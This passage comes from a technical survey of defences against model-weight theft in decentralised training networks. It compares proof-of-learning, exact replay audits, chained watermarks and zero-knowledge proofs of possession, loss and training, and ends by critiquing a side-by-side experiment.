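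In the preprint's experiments, the verifier compared honest records of image classifiers with seven forgeries. With the largest artificial datasets tested (500 or 1,000 images), the honest record scored higher than every forgery in all six combinations of model and dataset, with 1.07 to 1.41 times the accuracy of the best forgery. With only 10 or 100 images for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, a forgery scored highest every time.

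The margin was larger for the more complex dataset, which is encouraging, but these models were tiny compared with language models. The test also ranks only the claims a verifier receives. If a thief is the only claimant, there is no competing record, and the method sets no minimum accuracy the thief's record must reach.

### Replay without a tolerance

Another response is to remove the rounding differences. If training and replay give exactly the same result, the verifier can demand a perfect match, leaving a forger no tolerance to exploit. Early attempts did not achieve this. Jia and colleagues switched on the deterministic operations in PyTorch, a common training library, but a complete repeat of the ResNet-20 run still ended 57% as far from the original as an unrelated model. Accuracy also fell by more than one percentage point.

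More recent results are much better. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 LoRA fine-tuning steps on language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched the original bit for bit. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training.

This requires each checkpoint to contain everything that affects the next step, including the adapter's weights, the optimizer's running averages (which help determine how much each weight changes), the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. The verifier also needs the same type of graphics processor as the trainer and matching software. The deterministic calculations and record-keeping increased the 7-billion-parameter model's training time by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts.

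ReplayAudit is designed for a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider publishes a salted commitment to every step, each linked to the previous one, and seals the whole series when training ends. The auditor chooses random steps to replay only after the series is sealed, because a provider that knew the choice earlier could do those steps properly and fake the others. The full design takes its randomness from a public source, but the tested prototype generated it locally.

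In the main test, Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step run on a 7-billion-parameter model: a false loss report, a false report of how much the weights had changed, and a skipped update. The auditor selected ten steps at random and found the false weight-change report at the eighth step it checked. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, and would have taken longer if it hadn't stopped at the first fault it found. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults found them too.

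These experiments tested for faulty training, not theft. They show that an auditor can detect false steps in a record, but nobody submitted a stolen model with an invented history. An audit also doesn't show who owned the starting weights, unless the agreed specification fixes them.

### How many steps to check

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them are false, and the verifier selects s steps at random after the trainer has sealed the record. The chance of selecting at least one false step is

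P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s).

C(N, s) is the number of ways to select s steps from N, and C(N − k, s) is the number of selections that contain no false step. With one false step in 100, the formula reduces to P = s/100. The verifier therefore has to replay 90 steps for a 90% chance of catching it, only 10 fewer than in the whole run.

| False steps in a run of 100 | Steps to select for a 90% chance |
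|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 5 | 37 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 4 |

Replaying a selected step means starting from the last checkpoint, so it also covers any steps in between. This makes replay somewhat more likely to include a false step than selection alone. If a trainer skips five updates in a 200-step run with a checkpoint every five steps, selecting ten steps gives a 23% chance of choosing a false one and a 55% chance of replaying one.

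A verifier can also concentrate on suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by the loss and update size that the provider reported, then took most of the sample from the top 15%. When five steps in 100 used the wrong learning rate, this reduced the number of selections needed from 37 to 12 and the median audit time by 49%. When the provider skipped five updates, none of them ranked in the top 15%, so the verifier needed 46 selections and the audit took 38% longer than with purely random checks. Xia and colleagues calculated these sample sizes using the locations of the faults, which a real verifier wouldn't know.

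The provider also writes the reports used for the ranking, so it could make false steps look ordinary. In Jia and colleagues' method, the verifier avoids this problem by calculating the moves itself from the checkpoints.

A network looking for theft could reasonably combine these methods. If a forged record reaches the stolen weights in one jump, checking the largest move should find it. If the forger spreads the jump over many steps, many of them will be false, and a few random checks with exact replay should be enough. The network would also have to prescribe the training program, since any program that gives the same result twice will pass exact replay. None of the studies discussed here tested this combination against theft.

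### Accepting results by default

Exact replay is difficult when nodes use different hardware. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tolerance but applies it to gradients instead of weights, because later stages of a training step can scale down an irregular update so that the weights look normal. It also compares the whole spread of differences, because a single total can hide a large change to a few weights. The task's owner sets the tolerance by first running honest training on several kinds of graphics processor and measuring how much their gradients differ.

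OVIG uses "optimistic" verification, meaning the network accepts a result unless a check fails. After the provider commits to its record, the network selects random intervals and a committee replays them, even if nobody has disputed the result. The provider puts down a deposit and loses it if an interval fails.

Because random checks miss some cheating, the deposit must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the checks catch a cheat 10% of the time, the provider keeps the gain in nine cases out of ten, so the deposit must be more than nine times the gain. A small node may not be able to afford that.

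Su and colleagues tested OVIG against skipped data, outdated updates, lower-precision calculations, altered data, and an attacker who knew the limit and tried to stay within it. None of these attacks succeeded on the language, image-recognition or image-generation models tested. The original method of comparing weights let some attacks through even when the verifier had a checkpoint for every step.

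The system needed 14.3% more computation than unverified training, not counting the initial measurements. On a Qwen3 language model, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut the stored and transmitted evidence by a factor of 1,996. OVIG wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time when the training setup stayed the same. When Su and colleagues reused the limit with other data, model layers or hardware, the false rejection rate averaged 0.055%, with a maximum of 1.1%.

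Like ReplayAudit, OVIG checks whether a provider carried out a task specified by someone else. It could help against re-submission in a network that assigns every node a starting model and data, because a thief would need a record that fits the assigned task. An open competition lets contestants choose their own data and settings, so it has no assigned task to check the record against.

### Watermarks chained through training

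PoLO, the system that Deng and colleagues propose, replaces replay with a series of watermarks. The trainer divides the run into stretches called shards and proceeds as follows:

1. The trainer hashes the checkpoint from the end of the last shard together with the shard's number, the trainer's identity and a secret number from the verifier.
2. The hash determines a new watermark, the key for reading it and its position in the weights.
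3. The trainer continues training on the task while embedding this watermark, until at least 99% of its bits are readable.
4. The trainer adds a little random noise to some of the other weights to protect the training data, then saves the result as the next checkpoint.

The verifier checks a shard using the checkpoints before and after it, without needing the training data or repeating any training. It calculates the expected watermark from the first checkpoint and reads the actual one from the second. At least 70% of the bits must match, and the model must perform well enough on public test data. Changing an early checkpoint changes the next watermark, so a forger can't replace one part of the chain without redoing what follows. The last watermark is also evidence of ownership.

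Deng and colleagues measured these times in seconds:

| Model and task | Watermark length | Training with PoLO | PoLO verification | Verification by replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, small images | 2,048 bits | 991 | 83 | 892 |
| VGG16, larger images | 2,048 bits | 25,052 | 342 | 24,693 |
| MiniBERT, news articles | 2,048 bits | 2,573 | 56 | 2,496 |
| AlexNet, small images | 512 bits | 993 | 194 | 768 |

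With 2,048-bit watermarks, verification took 1.4% to 8.4% of the training time. With 512-bit watermarks, it took up to 19.5%, more than the 10% given in the paper's abstract. Shorter watermarks take less time to embed, so the run has more shards to check. The comparison also makes replay look slow, because the replay verifier repeated nearly the whole run instead of a sample.

Creating the proof added about 2% to AlexNet's training time, and Deng and colleagues report that accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. They used small networks, so their results don't show how well a language model would tolerate a new watermark in every shard.

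The protection against forgery is also weaker than reported in the abstract, where the original proof stays more than 90% detectable after attacks. When an attacker retrained the model to replace the owner's watermark, as few as 63.5% of the owner's bits remained readable. The share was below the 70% threshold in four of the 24 combinations of model, task and watermark length. The attacker's watermark was usually more than 95% readable, so in those four cases a verifier might recognise only the attacker.

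Deng and colleagues reply that such an attack isn't worthwhile because it takes at least as much work as honest training. In the fastest case, though, it took only 3% longer. Someone who has computing power but lacks the skill to train a good model might still find that attractive. The argument also applies only to marketplaces that refuse models without a valid watermark. Elsewhere, a thief could remove the watermark and use the model anyway.

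### The seven cases

Proof-of-learning doesn't search for copies. Jia and colleagues point out that a training record can't connect a model to an imitation of it. The network therefore has to find a suspicious pair of models by other means or require a training record with every submission. Requiring a record is stricter, because a thief then has to explain where the weights came from even if nobody recognises the copy.

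For an **exact copy** (case 1), comparing hashes finds the match. The training record should then identify the trainer, because a thief would have to forge a record of how training produced the weights. The reliability of this evidence depends on the verifier's checks, and forged records have passed the original checks.

**A copy with small changes** (case 2) should be close to the final weights in the owner's record, but won't match them exactly. If the copy is a rewritten LoRA adapter, its product BA should be close to the owner's. Rounding, adding noise and rewriting aren't training steps, so a thief who must submit a training record will also have trouble explaining the last change to the weights.

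**A copy trained further** (case 3) comes with a genuine record. The thief trained the model from stolen weights, so every step will pass replay, and only the starting point reveals the theft. Jia and colleagues therefore require either random starting weights or a record for the model that the trainer started from. Only the owner can supply that earlier record. The check is even simpler for LoRA adapters, because training normally starts with the matrix B set to zero, so any other starting values must have come from an earlier source.

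If the rules allow reuse, the same chain of records shows which steps each person contributed, which a watermark can't do. But each record adds a chance of error. If ten honest records each have a 99% chance of passing, all ten pass only about 90% of the time. Many public base models also have no published training record, so a network would need a list of approved starting models and their hashes.

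Proof-of-learning is particularly useful when the thief registers the weights first (case 4). The thief has the earlier date but no record of the training, so the owner can still win if the network's rules let a valid training record override the registration date. If the thief also stole the checkpoints and data lists, both have the same record, and the verifier has to rely on the dates of any checkpoints the owner committed to during training.

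For **a leak outside the network** (case 5), a training record helps little on its own, because the outsider doesn't have to submit one. The owner can prove that they trained the original model, but they need a watermark or fingerprint to show that the outsider is using it. The record also doesn't reveal which participant leaked the file.

**An honest model trained independently** (case 6) has its own training path, so its trainer can answer an accusation even if the two models behave alike. The main danger is that an honest node fails the check because it lost some checkpoints, uses unusual hardware or faces too strict a tolerance. When training can be replayed exactly, two contestants who run the same script with the same data, random seed and type of hardware may also produce identical files without copying, and both records will be valid.

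**A false accusation** (case 7) requires a forged path to the honest node's weights. Forging one that passed the original checks took less computation than honest training. As with watermark keys, the network should accept only records that the claimant committed to before the model became public. The honest node also needs its own dated record to prove that it did the training.

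## Zero-knowledge proofs: proving a claim without showing the weights

A verifier needs the trainer's checkpoints and data to replay part of a training run, and a dishonest verifier could steal both. A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer prove a claim without sharing them. The trainer (the prover) expresses the claim as a set of equations and proves that it knows secret numbers that solve them, without revealing the numbers. Checking the proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it takes far more computation than the work being proved.

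A zero-knowledge proof only helps against theft if a thief couldn't produce it too. Someone who has copied a model's weights can prove many true claims about them, so the choice of claim matters more than the choice of proof system.

### What the proof guarantees

The statement is the public claim, such as "I know weights with this digest". The witness is the secret information that makes it true, in this case the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, require four properties of a proof:

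- **Completeness:** an honest prover with a valid witness can convince an honest verifier.
- **Soundness:** a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing about the witness except that the statement is true.
- **Succinctness:** the size of the proof and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation it describes.

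A proof system is zero-knowledge if a simulator, a program without the witness (the prover's secret data, such as model weights), can produce transcripts that no efficient program can tell from real ones (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *zkLoRA*). A real proof therefore gives the verifier nothing useful that it couldn't have generated alone.

For claims about hashes, the proof system also needs knowledge soundness, which guarantees that a successful prover knows the witness, here the weights. Proving only that weights with a given digest exist would show nothing, because some file almost certainly exists for any digest.

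### One training step as equations

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, using only addition and multiplication. Consider a model with a single weight w that predicts wx for an input x. If the right answer is y and the loss is ½(wx − y)², the gradient is (wx − y)x. With a learning rate of ¼, one training step gives the new weight

w′ = w − ¼(wx − y)x.

For w = 3, x = 2 and y = 10, the model predicts 6, the gradient is −8 and the new weight is 5. Two equations describe this step, with p standing for the prediction:

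- w · x = p, or 3 · 2 = 6
- x · (p − y) = 4(w − w′), or 2 · (−4) = 4 · (−2)

Each equation, or constraint, contains one multiplication of two secret numbers. A set of constraints that describes a whole computation is an arithmetic circuit.

These two constraints don't prove that anyone trained the weight. A thief who has the weight 5 can set w = 5 and every other secret number to 0, and both equations hold. If the rules require a start at w = 3, the thief can invent the training example x = 1, y = 11, which also leads to 5. A useful statement must therefore include commitments to the starting weight and the data, both made before the theft. The circuit recomputes these commitments from the secret numbers.

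Fractions add more constraints. A prover can store 1.50 and 2.25 as 150 and 225, but their product, 33,750, represents 3.3750, which has four decimal places instead of two. Dropping the last two digits would fix this, but that is neither an addition nor a multiplication. The prover can instead show that 33,750 = 100 · 337 + 50 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99. A neural network needs this kind of correction after a huge number of multiplications. Garg, Goel and colleagues name it as one of the main obstacles to proving training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023).

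### How Groth16 produces a short proof

Groth16, which the cryptographer Jens Groth published in 2016, combines all the constraints into one equation between polynomials. For the training step above, it works like this:

1. Number the constraints 1 and 2. Find a polynomial A(t) that gives the left-hand factors at t = 1 and t = 2 (3 and 2), a polynomial B(t) that gives the right-hand factors (2 and −4), and a polynomial C(t) that gives the products (6 and −8). These are A = 4 − t, B = 8 − 6t and C = 20 − 14t.
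2. Since both constraints hold, A·B − C is zero at t = 1 and t = 2, so it must be a multiple of (t − 1)(t − 2). Here it equals 6(t − 1)(t − 2).
3. If the prover falsely claims a new weight of 6, C becomes 24 − 18t. Now A·B − C equals 4 at t = 2, so it isn't a multiple of (t − 1)(t − 2).
4. The verifier tests the polynomial equation at a single secret point s. Two different polynomials can agree at only as many points as their degree. With a few million constraints and about 2²⁵⁴ possible points, a false equation will almost certainly fail.

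The prover must not know s, or it could construct polynomials that agree only at s. A setup procedure therefore draws s and publishes encoded powers of it, such as g^s and g^(s²), that nobody can feasibly use to recover s. The prover combines these into three encoded values and adds random masks to hide the witness. The verifier checks the equation with a pairing, an operation that can multiply two encoded numbers. Further secret values from the setup force the prover to use the same w, x and y in all three polynomials.

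The proof consists of these three values, however many constraints there are. In the tests in *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023), a proof took up about 128 bytes. But the prover's work grows with the computation. Multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices required 1.1 million constraints, a 216 MB prover key, 57 seconds of setup and 19 seconds of proving.

Anyone who keeps s after the setup can forge proofs. Networks usually have several parties generate s jointly, which is safe as long as at least one deletes its share. Each new circuit also needs a new setup, so a contest that lets entrants choose their own architecture would need many setups.

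Groth16 is impractical for proving training because the prover must hold the record of the whole computation in memory. Garg and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to prove that a linear model was trained correctly, using another general-purpose system, which ran out of memory with only 2,000 examples.

### How newer systems handle language models

The systems tested on language models mostly rely on the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a large table to a claim about one random point. Suppose a prover has committed to a table containing 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims that the entries sum to 10. Two binary digits, x₁ and x₂, give each entry's position, and the function f(x₁, x₂) = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ returns the entry.

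1. The prover adds up the entries over x₂ and sends the result, g(x₁) = 4 + 2x₁. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 14. The prover sends h(x₂) = f(5, x₂) = 8 − 2x₂, and the verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 14.
3. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and calculates h(7) = −6. The prover opens its commitment to show that f(5, 7) is indeed −6.

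A prover who claims a false total has to send a false polynomial at some point, and a random number will almost certainly expose it. Each round halves the table, so a table with a billion entries takes only 30 rounds. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the same method works for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model. (The real systems also hide the intermediate polynomials, which would otherwise reveal something about the table.)

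For functions such as softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. Liao and colleagues use tables with 65,536 entries and split each softmax input into five parts, each with its own table.

These systems use commitments that need no secret setup, but their proofs are megabytes long instead of 128 bytes. The prover can also generate the random numbers itself by hashing all its earlier messages. The proof is then a single file that any number of verifiers can check without the prover being online.

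### Four claims about a model

A trainer could prove four increasingly informative claims about hidden weights:

| Claim | Could a thief who has only the weights prove it too? |
|---|---|
| (a) Possession: I know weights with this hash | Yes |
| (b) Watermark: these weights carry my mark | Not with the owner's registered key, but possibly with a key made afterwards |
| (c) Loss: these weights reach this loss | Yes |
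| (d) Training: these weights came from this training on this committed data | No, unless the thief can invent suitable data or exploit a tolerance |

All four need protection against a simpler kind of theft, which is copying the proof itself. The proof is a file that convinces a verifier no matter who sends it, so Bob can copy Alice's proof, sign it himself and submit it without ever having had the weights. A commitment that leaves out the key has the same weakness. If the network uses Groth16, rejecting duplicate files doesn't stop Bob, because anyone can turn a valid Groth16 proof into a different-looking proof of the same statement.

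Alice therefore has to make her public key part of the statement. The simplest way is to have the circuit recompute the commitment H(w ‖ r ‖ pk) from the section on commit-and-reveal, where r is the salt and pk is her key. If Bob substitutes his own key, the proof fails. This prevents him from copying the proof, but if he also has the weights, he can generate a new one with his own key.

### Possession

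A proof of possession shows that a participant had the file and didn't just copy someone else's commitment. It doesn't show where the file came from, so if two participants can prove possession, the verifier has to rely on the dates of their commitments.

A zero-knowledge proof is more useful in a contest that keeps the weights hidden. Salted commitments would hide that two entrants had submitted the same weights. The network could require each entrant to also publish an unsalted digest and prove that both values come from the same weights. Matching digests would then reveal exact copies without anyone disclosing their weights, but changing a single weight would still defeat the check.

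Ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256 work on individual bits, so proving their output correct takes many constraints. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) instead uses hash functions designed for proof systems.

### Watermarks

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that opponents who learn a watermark's trigger can remove or forge the mark. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that the mark is present without revealing the key.

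Sheybani and colleagues built such a proof for image classifiers. The suspect's model is public, while the triggers, the message and the rest of the key are secret. The circuit runs the model on the triggers up to the marked layer, averages the activations there, converts them into bits using the secret key, and compares the bits with the message. The proof succeeds if the share of wrong bits is below a public limit. In the fastest example, proving took 11 seconds and verification one millisecond. The marks were in the first hidden layer. Deeper marks would take longer to prove because the circuit would have to run more of the model.

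A mark written directly into public weights should be easier to prove, because reading it only requires multiplying secret key numbers by known weights. Groth16 needs no separate constraint for multiplying by a known number.

Sheybani and colleagues assume that the prover follows the protocol honestly, but a dishonest claimant could fit a key to somebody else's model and then produce a valid proof that this key finds a mark. The circuit should therefore also check the key against a commitment older than the suspect's model. The limits on choosing keys described in the watermarking section still apply, since a proof can't show that the accuser chose an unusual trigger.

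*Provable Watermark Extraction* (Bagad, Domb and colleagues, 2025) describes zkDL++, a system that proves a watermark is present in an image rather than in a model's weights. A secret neural network, the extractor, reads watermarks from images made by a watermarked generator. The owner commits to the extractor's weights when the watermarking system is published, so nobody can later design an extractor that finds a watermark in a chosen image.

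Producing the proof for a 128 × 128 image took 5.4 minutes on a desktop with an RTX 4080 graphics card. Such a proof could help an owner whose model leaks to an outside image service. But the mark only shows which generator made the image, so the owner also has to show that the image came from the suspect's service and not from a legitimate copy of the model.

### Loss

A proof of loss could let a network score a model without downloading it. In the protocol by Liang and colleagues, the trainer first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the committed model's loss on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them.

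| Model size | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s |
| 13 billion parameters | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

These times are for one text of 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. Liang and colleagues timed the model's main operations separately, using artificial numbers of the right dimensions, and added up the results instead of timing complete proofs. For the 13-billion-parameter model and others in the scaling study, they estimated some of the operations' times from measurements at other sizes, so a complete proof might take longer. When other users shared the graphics processor, some operations took up to 70 times as long.

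Committing to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, committing to a 13-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour. The trainer does this only once per model. The proof applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to multiples of a fixed step, so the copy's loss may differ slightly from the original's.

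A close contest between two models would need more than one text. Subnet 9 required a 0.5% improvement in loss, which is about 0.012 for a model with a perplexity of 10. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 512 tokens has a standard error of about 0.09. Testing both models on the same text cancels some of this noise, but probably not enough to decide the contest with one short text.

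A thief can prove what loss the stolen weights achieve as easily as the owner can, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance. The proof is more useful for preventing theft, because only the winner of a contest would have to reveal the weights, and only after the deadline.

### Training

A proof of training is the only one of the four that addresses who trained the model. The prover commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that a stated algorithm produced the model from the data. Garg and colleagues introduced the idea and named disputes over model theft as one use.

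Garg and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. The dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB. Ordinary training took about one second. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for data checks that the trainer can reuse for other models. They kept memory use down by combining two techniques. One efficiently handles operations such as dropping digits but produces very large proofs, and the other compresses the proofs for additions and multiplications.

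Kaizen (2024) extended proofs of training to deep neural networks. Its proofs cover each complete step of gradient descent, including backpropagation, which calculates the gradient layer by layer. According to Liang and colleagues, proving one step took 882 seconds for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. No public implementation was available, so they took this figure from Kaizen's paper rather than measuring it on the hardware they used for their own tests.

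LoRA makes it feasible to prove training for larger models because the base weights stay frozen, so the prover has to prove weight updates only for the adapter. The prover still has to prove how data passes through the whole model, since the adapter's gradient depends on it.

| System | Model | Proving time | Time for 1,000 steps | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 518 s, plus 3,690 s for data checks (whole run) | – | 26.5 s |
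| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1M parameters | 882 s per step | 10 days | 0.13 s |
| VFT, rank 8–16 | LoRA adapter, base model not named | 16.8–31.2 s per step | 5–9 hours | Under 0.2 s |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA adapters, 3B–13B base models | 122–249 s per step | 34–69 hours | 1.9–3.7 s |

VeriLoRA, which Liao and colleagues first published as zkLoRA, proves all the calculations in a fine-tuning step: running the model, calculating the gradients and updating the adapters. The adapters change one attention matrix in each layer. The tests used one training example per step and ran on one A100 with 80 GB of memory, in a server with 192 processor cores and about 500 GB of ordinary memory. The proving times exclude the commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds and were 136 to 233 MB in size. A longer run might be able to reuse the part of the commitments that covers the frozen base model.

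Replaying training is much faster than proving it. The 100-step run that Xia and colleagues audited took 363 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, so repeating all of it would take about six minutes. Proving 100 steps at VeriLoRA's speeds would take between 3.4 and 6.9 hours. However, replay requires the trainer to show the verifier the data and checkpoints, and the verifier has to own suitable hardware.

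VFT (Verifiable Fine-Tuning), by Akgül and colleagues, covers more of the training procedure. Its proof connects a public hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the dataset and a declared training program to the final weights. It also covers the selection of examples for each step and AdamW, the optimizer most people use for fine-tuning. The system merges the proofs for individual steps into one final proof of 4 to 6 MB. Merging 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs.

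The step times are for texts of 2,048 tokens on a server with two to four 80 GB graphics processors. Proving a step used 23.6 GB of memory for a rank-8 adapter and 37.9 GB for rank 16. The approximations that make the training easier to prove raised perplexity by 2% to 3%, so this defence reduces the model's utility somewhat.

VFT's speed is difficult to judge because the paper doesn't name the base model or give its size. Akgül and colleagues estimate a few million constraints for a step in one attention block. In Groth16, that would cover only a few multiplications of 128 × 128 matrices, far less than an attention block in a modern language model needs. Different proof systems count constraints differently, but the estimate is low enough that VFT's times aren't evidence that it is several times faster than VeriLoRA.

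(The 0.18 seconds that Lui and colleagues report for their zero-knowledge defence appears to be for verifying a property of hidden weights, so it isn't comparable to the cost of proving training.)

### Whether a thief could prove training

*A2-DIDM* (Xie, Gai and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways for a thief with only the final weights to fake a training history. The thief could draw a smooth path from random weights to the stolen ones, start from weights already close to them, or use the stolen model's answers to train towards it. A proof of training rules out the smooth path because every step has to follow from the committed data. The network has to fix the starting weights or publish a list of approved ones to prevent a thief from starting from nearby weights.

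The thief might still design data that leads to the stolen weights. In the one-weight example, a single invented data point was enough. This should be much harder for a model with millions of weights, but none of these systems proves that it is infeasible. The network can avoid the problem by assigning the data or by accepting only datasets that the trainer committed to before the disputed weights existed.

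Approximations create another opening for forgers. In VFT, an updated number may differ from the exact result by a tolerance that includes the error allowed in softmax, which is 0.003 by default. If the circuit applies this tolerance to each weight, as the description suggests, the tolerance is larger than a typical training step. AdamW typically changes a weight by about the learning rate in each step, and for LoRA that is often between 0.0001 and 0.001. A forger might be able to move gradually to the stolen weights while keeping every step within the tolerance, much as forgers did with early proof-of-learning.

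Akgül and colleagues say that their limits on each step prevent such attacks. They confirmed that proofs fail when someone changes the learning rate or optimizer settings, but they don't report trying to reach stolen weights.

VFT's listed public inputs also don't include the trainer's key, so someone who obtains the final weights could submit them with a copy of the owner's proof. Adding the key to the training program's description, which the proof already covers, would prevent this.

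### Proving that a model is close to the optimum

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that the final weights are close to the best possible weights for the committed data, rather than proving each training step. The size of the statement therefore doesn't depend on the number of steps. They also wanted to solve a problem with proofs of training. A prover who can choose the random seed may be able to bias the model while following the algorithm correctly.

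The one-weight model shows how a prover can establish the distance from the optimum using only the final gradient. For the example x = 2, y = 10, the best weight is 5 and the gradient at any weight w is 4(w − 5). If the gradient is 0.4, the weight must be exactly 0.1 away from the optimum.

This approach works only for models whose training is a convex optimization problem, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. These include linear and logistic regression, even when the logistic regression is trained on the outputs of a frozen language model. Training a LoRA adapter is not convex because the loss depends on the product of two trained matrices, B and A, so a small gradient doesn't show that the weights are close to optimal.

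A proof that weights are optimal for a dataset is also weaker evidence against theft. Two people who train honestly on the same data will end up near the same optimum, so the proof can't distinguish an honest trainer from a thief who has the data and copies the weights. A thief without the data can take random inputs and label them with the stolen model's answers. For linear regression, the stolen weights are then optimal for the invented dataset. As with proofs of training, the network would have to assign the data or require trainers to commit to it early.

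### The seven cases

The table compares a proof of possession (a) with a proof of training (d), assuming that both include the prover's key and that the network chooses the starting weights and data.

| Case | Proof of possession | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact copy | The thief can produce one, so the older commitment decides | The thief lacks the data and can't produce one honestly |
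| 2. Copy with small changes | The thief can produce one for the new digest | Rounding or adding noise isn't a valid training step |
| 3. Copy trained further | The thief can produce one for the new digest | The thief can prove the extra steps, but not an approved start |
| 4. Copy taken before the owner registers it | Supports the thief, who has the older commitment | Supports the owner, if the rules let it override the older date |
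| 5. Leak outside the network | The outsider doesn't have to prove anything | Shows who trained the original, but not who is using it |
| 6. Honest model trained independently | The digests differ, so there is no false alarm | The honest trainer can prove its own training |
| 7. False accusation | The accuser can produce one once the weights are public | The accuser would need a forged training history |

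Neither proof searches for copies, and proof-of-learning doesn't either. If the weights stay hidden, verifiers can't compare files, so a slightly altered copy (case 2) is harder to notice than in an open contest. The network would therefore have to require a proof of training with every submission.

To detect a copy that was trained further (case 3), the verifier checks whether the hash of the starting weights is on the approved list. This is simple if everyone starts from the same public model with a new adapter. If the rules allow reuse, participants can chain their proofs as they would chain training records, but without revealing any weights.

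When the thief registers first (case 4), a proof of training, like a training record, doesn't help if the thief also took the data and the other secret inputs. The owner would then need an earlier commitment to the dataset as evidence. For a leak (case 5), the owner can combine a proof of training with a proof that the outsider's model carries the owner's watermark.

The main risk for an honest trainer (case 6) is lacking the resources to produce a proof. A network that treats a missing proof as a sign of theft will wrongly reject that trainer's node. Akgül and colleagues suggest checking only some of the steps in a network with many nodes. In their simulation with 200 nodes, checking 10% of the steps in each round detected a false learning rate or forbidden data more than 99% of the time within two rounds. They didn't test this against stolen weights.

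A false accuser (case 7) can copy published weights and immediately prove possession of them, so the network should ignore any proof of possession based on a commitment made after publication. It should also ignore a proof of training if the dataset was committed after publication, since an accuser who has seen the weights can try to invent data that training would turn into them.

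## A side-by-side test of the four defences

The studies discussed so far used different models, data and hardware, so the overheads they report are hard to compare. Lui and colleagues tested all four defences on the same task, protecting a newly trained adapter from theft. Several of their figures can't apply to the defences as explained in earlier sections, although the results seem to strongly favour zero-knowledge proofs.

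### The experiment

On one laptop, Lui and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The training set had 200 example conversations. They went through it four times and updated the weights after every eight examples, so each run had 100 training steps. To test the watermark, they used two more sets of examples, ten about animals and ten about food. They measured each model's loss on 1,000 examples that weren't in its training data, and compared it with the loss of an unprotected adapter.

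| Defence | Thefts detected | Loss | Protection time | Storage | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.710 | – | – | – |
| Watermark | 100% | 1.924 | 893 s | 0.005 MB | Under 0.001 s |
| Commit-and-reveal | 100% | 1.710 | 6,247 s | 12.9 MB | 0.050 s |
| Proof-of-learning | 100% | 1.697 | 4,498 s | 0.007 MB | 0.010 s |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 100% | 1.710 | 0.18 s | 0.0006 MB | 0.092 s |

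Lui and colleagues conclude that all four defences are viable and that the choice depends on the network's priorities. They recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which took the least time and storage and keep the weights private, for most uses. They recommend proof-of-learning where model quality matters most, watermarks for quick prototypes because they are simple to build, and commit-and-reveal for competitions because it establishes who came first.

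The model trained with proof-of-learning had a slightly lower loss than the unprotected one. Lui and colleagues suggest that the more structured training might have helped, but caution that the difference of 0.013 is "likely within the natural variance of neural network training". Their caution seems right, since keeping a record of training shouldn't change what a model learns.

These figures come from the fifth version of the survey, which Lui and colleagues released in February 2026. There appears to be no later version and no public code for the experiment, so what the figures measure is inferred below from the published description and the known resource requirements of the same operations.

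### What perfect detection shows

One would expect perfect detection of an exact copy (case 1). Lui and colleagues write that they used "multiple theft scenarios", but they don't describe them or say how many times they ran each. They report no tests with altered copies or further training, so the experiment probably covers only case 1.

The result could be very different in the other cases. Lui and colleagues say that verification in commit-and-reveal, for example, consists of matching parameters. That might tolerate a little added noise, but rewriting the adapter in an equivalent form (case 2) would defeat it, and if the thief had registered first (case 4), a match would count against the owner.

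The paper also reports no false alarm rate, which has to be measured on honest models (cases 6 and 7). A program that labelled every submission as stolen would also detect 100% of thefts. The paper defines effectiveness as "binary detection accuracy", which could include honest models, but it gives no separate result for them.

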